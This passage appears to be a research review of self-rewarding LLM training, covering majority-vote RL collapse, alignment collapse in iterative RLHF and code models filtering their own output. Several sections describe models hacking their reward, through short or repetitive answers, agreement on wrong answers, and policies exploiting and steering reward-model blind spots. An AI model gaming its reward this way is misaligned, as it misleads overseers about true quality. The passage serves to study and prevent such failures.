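He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the dynamics with the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. If the policy trains to the optimum in each round, with its current version as the reference, each round multiplies the majority answer's probability by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.45, the correct one 0.40, and the rest share 0.15. With $\beta = 1$, five rounds raise the wrong answer to about 99% and cut the correct one to 0.6%. A true reward would have raised the correct answer to 99%. The calculation assumes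 that the same answer wins every vote. Real training takes only one step between votes, so it should converge more slowly than the rate in He and colleagues' theorem.

When the majority answer is right, the same process removes mistakes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) makes this distinction in a proposition headed "Model Collapse", which states that the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1 and that the result is reward hacking if that answer is wrong.

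### How long the gains last

He and colleagues tested five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, again with the DAPO problems. They tuned the settings separately for each reward, and nearly all of them eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting model. With majority voting, Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, and the share of correct rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200. A 1.5B model that had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept that share above 80% throughout.

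The kind of failure depends on what earns a high score:

| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Gradual decline as the model agreed on wrong answers |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole output | Few tokens, each very likely | Very short answers |
| Low entropy or high log-probability, averaged per token | Predictable text | Repetition |

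The third reward can favour an answer simply because it is short. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.35, while for a hundred such tokens it is about 0.00003. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a different failure with majority voting, in which the model's reasoning steps were correct but it gave "0" as its final answer because the reward favoured agreement with its other attempts.

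Models are much less likely to exploit the reward when they train on a small dataset. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps, performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few problems, a model quickly settles on one answer to each, so all its attempts agree and the updates stop. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the attempts disagree, so the model can still increase its reward by learning a shortcut that works on all of them.

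### Why wrong votes can still help

He et al. also trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, and scores on other benchmarks still improved. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines the gradients from many problems, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless they push the model in a common direction.

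In tests on five models, the update from majority votes pointed the same way on average as the update from true answers. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the two was 1 within the margin of error. Reversing 20% of the true rewards at random also left the direction intact. But reversing the same share by a rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, lowered the cosine to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the right direction.

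This fits the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Early on, a model makes different mistakes on different problems, and these mostly cancel. But giving the same answer to every problem is an error in the same direction each time, so larger batches would not average it out once it starts to spread.

Wilson and colleagues' training runs are too short to test the later stage. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for about 20 steps of 256 problems, or 5,120 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model had trained on at least 6,400 when it peaked. On MATH-500, the majority answer among 64 attempts was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true answers. Training on votes mostly made single attempts agree with the majority.

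The widening gap between the reward and true accuracy was also an early warning. It grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in the run with votes but stayed at 9 to 10 in the run with true answers. Coverage was less affected. After ten steps, the model trained with votes solved 86.2% of the hardest problems within 64 attempts, compared with 85.5% for the model trained with true answers.

### When the policy supplies the reward model's data

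In iterative RLHF, developers periodically retrain the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's outputs, to correct its errors on the kinds of outputs the policy now produces. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this retraining can instead make errors worse, because the policy also influences what the next reward model learns.

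Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\phi$ the reward model's, and $J$ the usual penalised reward. Retraining on the policy's outputs gives the reward model parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$. The full gradient of the policy's objective then has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

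The first part raises the probability of outputs that score well now. The second, the steering term, accounts for how those outputs will change later scores after people label them and the reward model is retrained. Standard algorithms treat the reward model as fixed and drop the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the exploitative outputs reinforces the errors.

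Even accurate new labels could reinforce an error. In small-scale tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true quality of outputs, and a larger reward model substantially improved standard training. This is probably because a simple model can correct its scores for some outputs only by making them worse for others, and the policy then shifts toward those other outputs.

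Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), restores an approximation of the steering term. In the simplest version, an output with score $r$ and true value $U$ gets the corrected score

$$r - \gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction and the last factor measures how easily retraining can change the score. Suppose that $\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$ is 0.5. An output that scores 8 but is worth 4 drops to 6, and one that scores 5 but is worth 7 rises to 6.

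This simplification changes the incentive. The exact steering term favours outputs whose labels will raise the policy's later scores, whether or not its outputs merit them. The simplified term pulls each score towards the output's true value, and would bring it all the way there if $\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$ were 1. This gives the policy outside information that standard training lacks. Since developers don't know $U$, Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version, which estimates the error from how the scores changed between the last two reward models, because a score that fell after retraining was probably too high.

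They first tested the version that uses the true value. The task was artificial, with ten dimensions and a single best point. The reward model was a small neural network that received five new samples in each of 4,000 rounds. Standard training moved towards the best point and then drifted away, whereas FPO converged on it.

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest corrected or uncorrected score. A frozen Llama model stood in for human raters. The trained models then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers.

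| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First's share, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the rater's preferences vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the rater's preferences vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is the fairer test because that version does not use the simulated rater to choose an answer, but its advantage is small. The comparisons also leave out the model from before training, so they can't show whether standard training made the answers worse. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure variety, and they distinguish their effect from model collapse, which they attribute to passive drift.

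### Code models that review their own code

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studied self-judgement without reinforcement learning. In each of five rounds, a code model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and that same model was then fine-tuned on the selection. One filter accepted any program that Python could compile. Another asked the model to label programs "good" or "bad" and kept the quarter for which it most strongly preferred "good". The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on two test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

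| Model | Before training | No review | Compile check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

Every model got much worse under every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training needs external verification, but these scores are poor evidence for that. Three of the four models had their best final HumanEval+ score with self-review, and two did best on MBPP+ with no review.

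The stronger evidence against self-review is that it was no better than random selection at finding programs that ran. In Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, 32.0% of the programs it accepted passed an execution check, compared with 33.4% without review and 89.8% with the compile check.

The execution check was lenient, however, because it allowed import errors. In a separate analysis of 500 programs from a run with the compile check, only 11.4% ran without an error. Another 78.0% stopped with an import error but still passed the execution check, bringing the pass rate to 89.4%. None of the filters tested whether a program solved its problem, so the experiment compares self-review with a weak outside check.

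Song and colleagues also prove that a reviewer that gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write has no effect on the training data. They call this the rubber-stamp regime, and they report in the abstract that acceptance scores rose while correctness fell. The results tables omit those scores and list only the self-review filter's acceptance rate, which they fixed at 25%.

A rubber stamp leaves the recursive loop running without selection, whereas under GRPO it would simply stop the updates.

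### Exploiting the reward and losing the tail

Reward exploitation means that outputs score higher than they should, given their true quality. Tail loss can occur regardless of how good the remaining outputs are. The table shows how the two can occur separately or together.

| Situation | Reward exploitation? | Loss of good rare outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate check accepts two methods, and the common one displaces the rare one | No | Yes |
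| A reward model overrates long answers, and the policy pads every answer | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A vote favours a wrong answer over a less common correct one | Yes | Yes |
| The policy gives one answer to every problem | Yes | Yes |

Majority voting links reward errors to lost diversity because it scores an answer by its popularity. When a wrong answer leads, each update that makes it more likely also increases its undeserved reward and takes some of that probability from the less common correct answer. Retraining a reward model could also link the two problems. If the policy stops producing a good kind of answer, nobody labels new examples of it, so there is no direct evidence to correct a reward model that undervalues it.

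Measuring variety alone can't detect exploitation. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Llama models kept more varied outputs than Qwen models throughout training and reached the maximum training reward sooner, yet improved less on new problems. The Llama models' reasoning steps often did not support their final answers. To detect exploitation, researchers need to compare the training reward with an independent score for the same outputs.

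### How much outside checking is enough?

Very few true answers seem to be needed to stop training before a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on all their tests. Stopping there preserves the gains but does not extend them.

Some methods delay collapse without using any correct answers. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of the problems where the majority vote was strongest, the model kept improving through three passes. Labels from a frozen copy of the starting model also kept training stable, with similar performance. But Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels delivered far less of the correct update than fresh votes did, although they were nearly as accurate. The two results are compatible if the model learns less from frozen labels as it improves,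 but those labels don't change when its answers converge on the same mistake.

To keep improving, a model needs a check that tests the right thing, and where the check comes from may matter less than how easy it is to get right. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models judged their own solutions to Countdown puzzles, which take only simple arithmetic to check, and their accuracy kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two judging prompts tried, so this kind of self-checking can be fragile. In the planning experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, performance also improved steadily with an outside validator.

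A weak check or a small amount of good data may not be enough. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the model kept 36% of its original score after five rounds without any filter, 25% with a compile check, and 18% with a compile check plus 5% fresh, verified training data. These look like single runs, so the order may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that 5% was enough.

The judge also has no safe error rate. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that training can still work when the reward is wrong 30% of the time if the errors are unrelated, while a 20% error rate can badly misdirect training if the errors follow a rule. None of these studies varied the share of true rewards in a long self-rewarding run, which would be the most direct way to find out how much outside checking prevents collapse.
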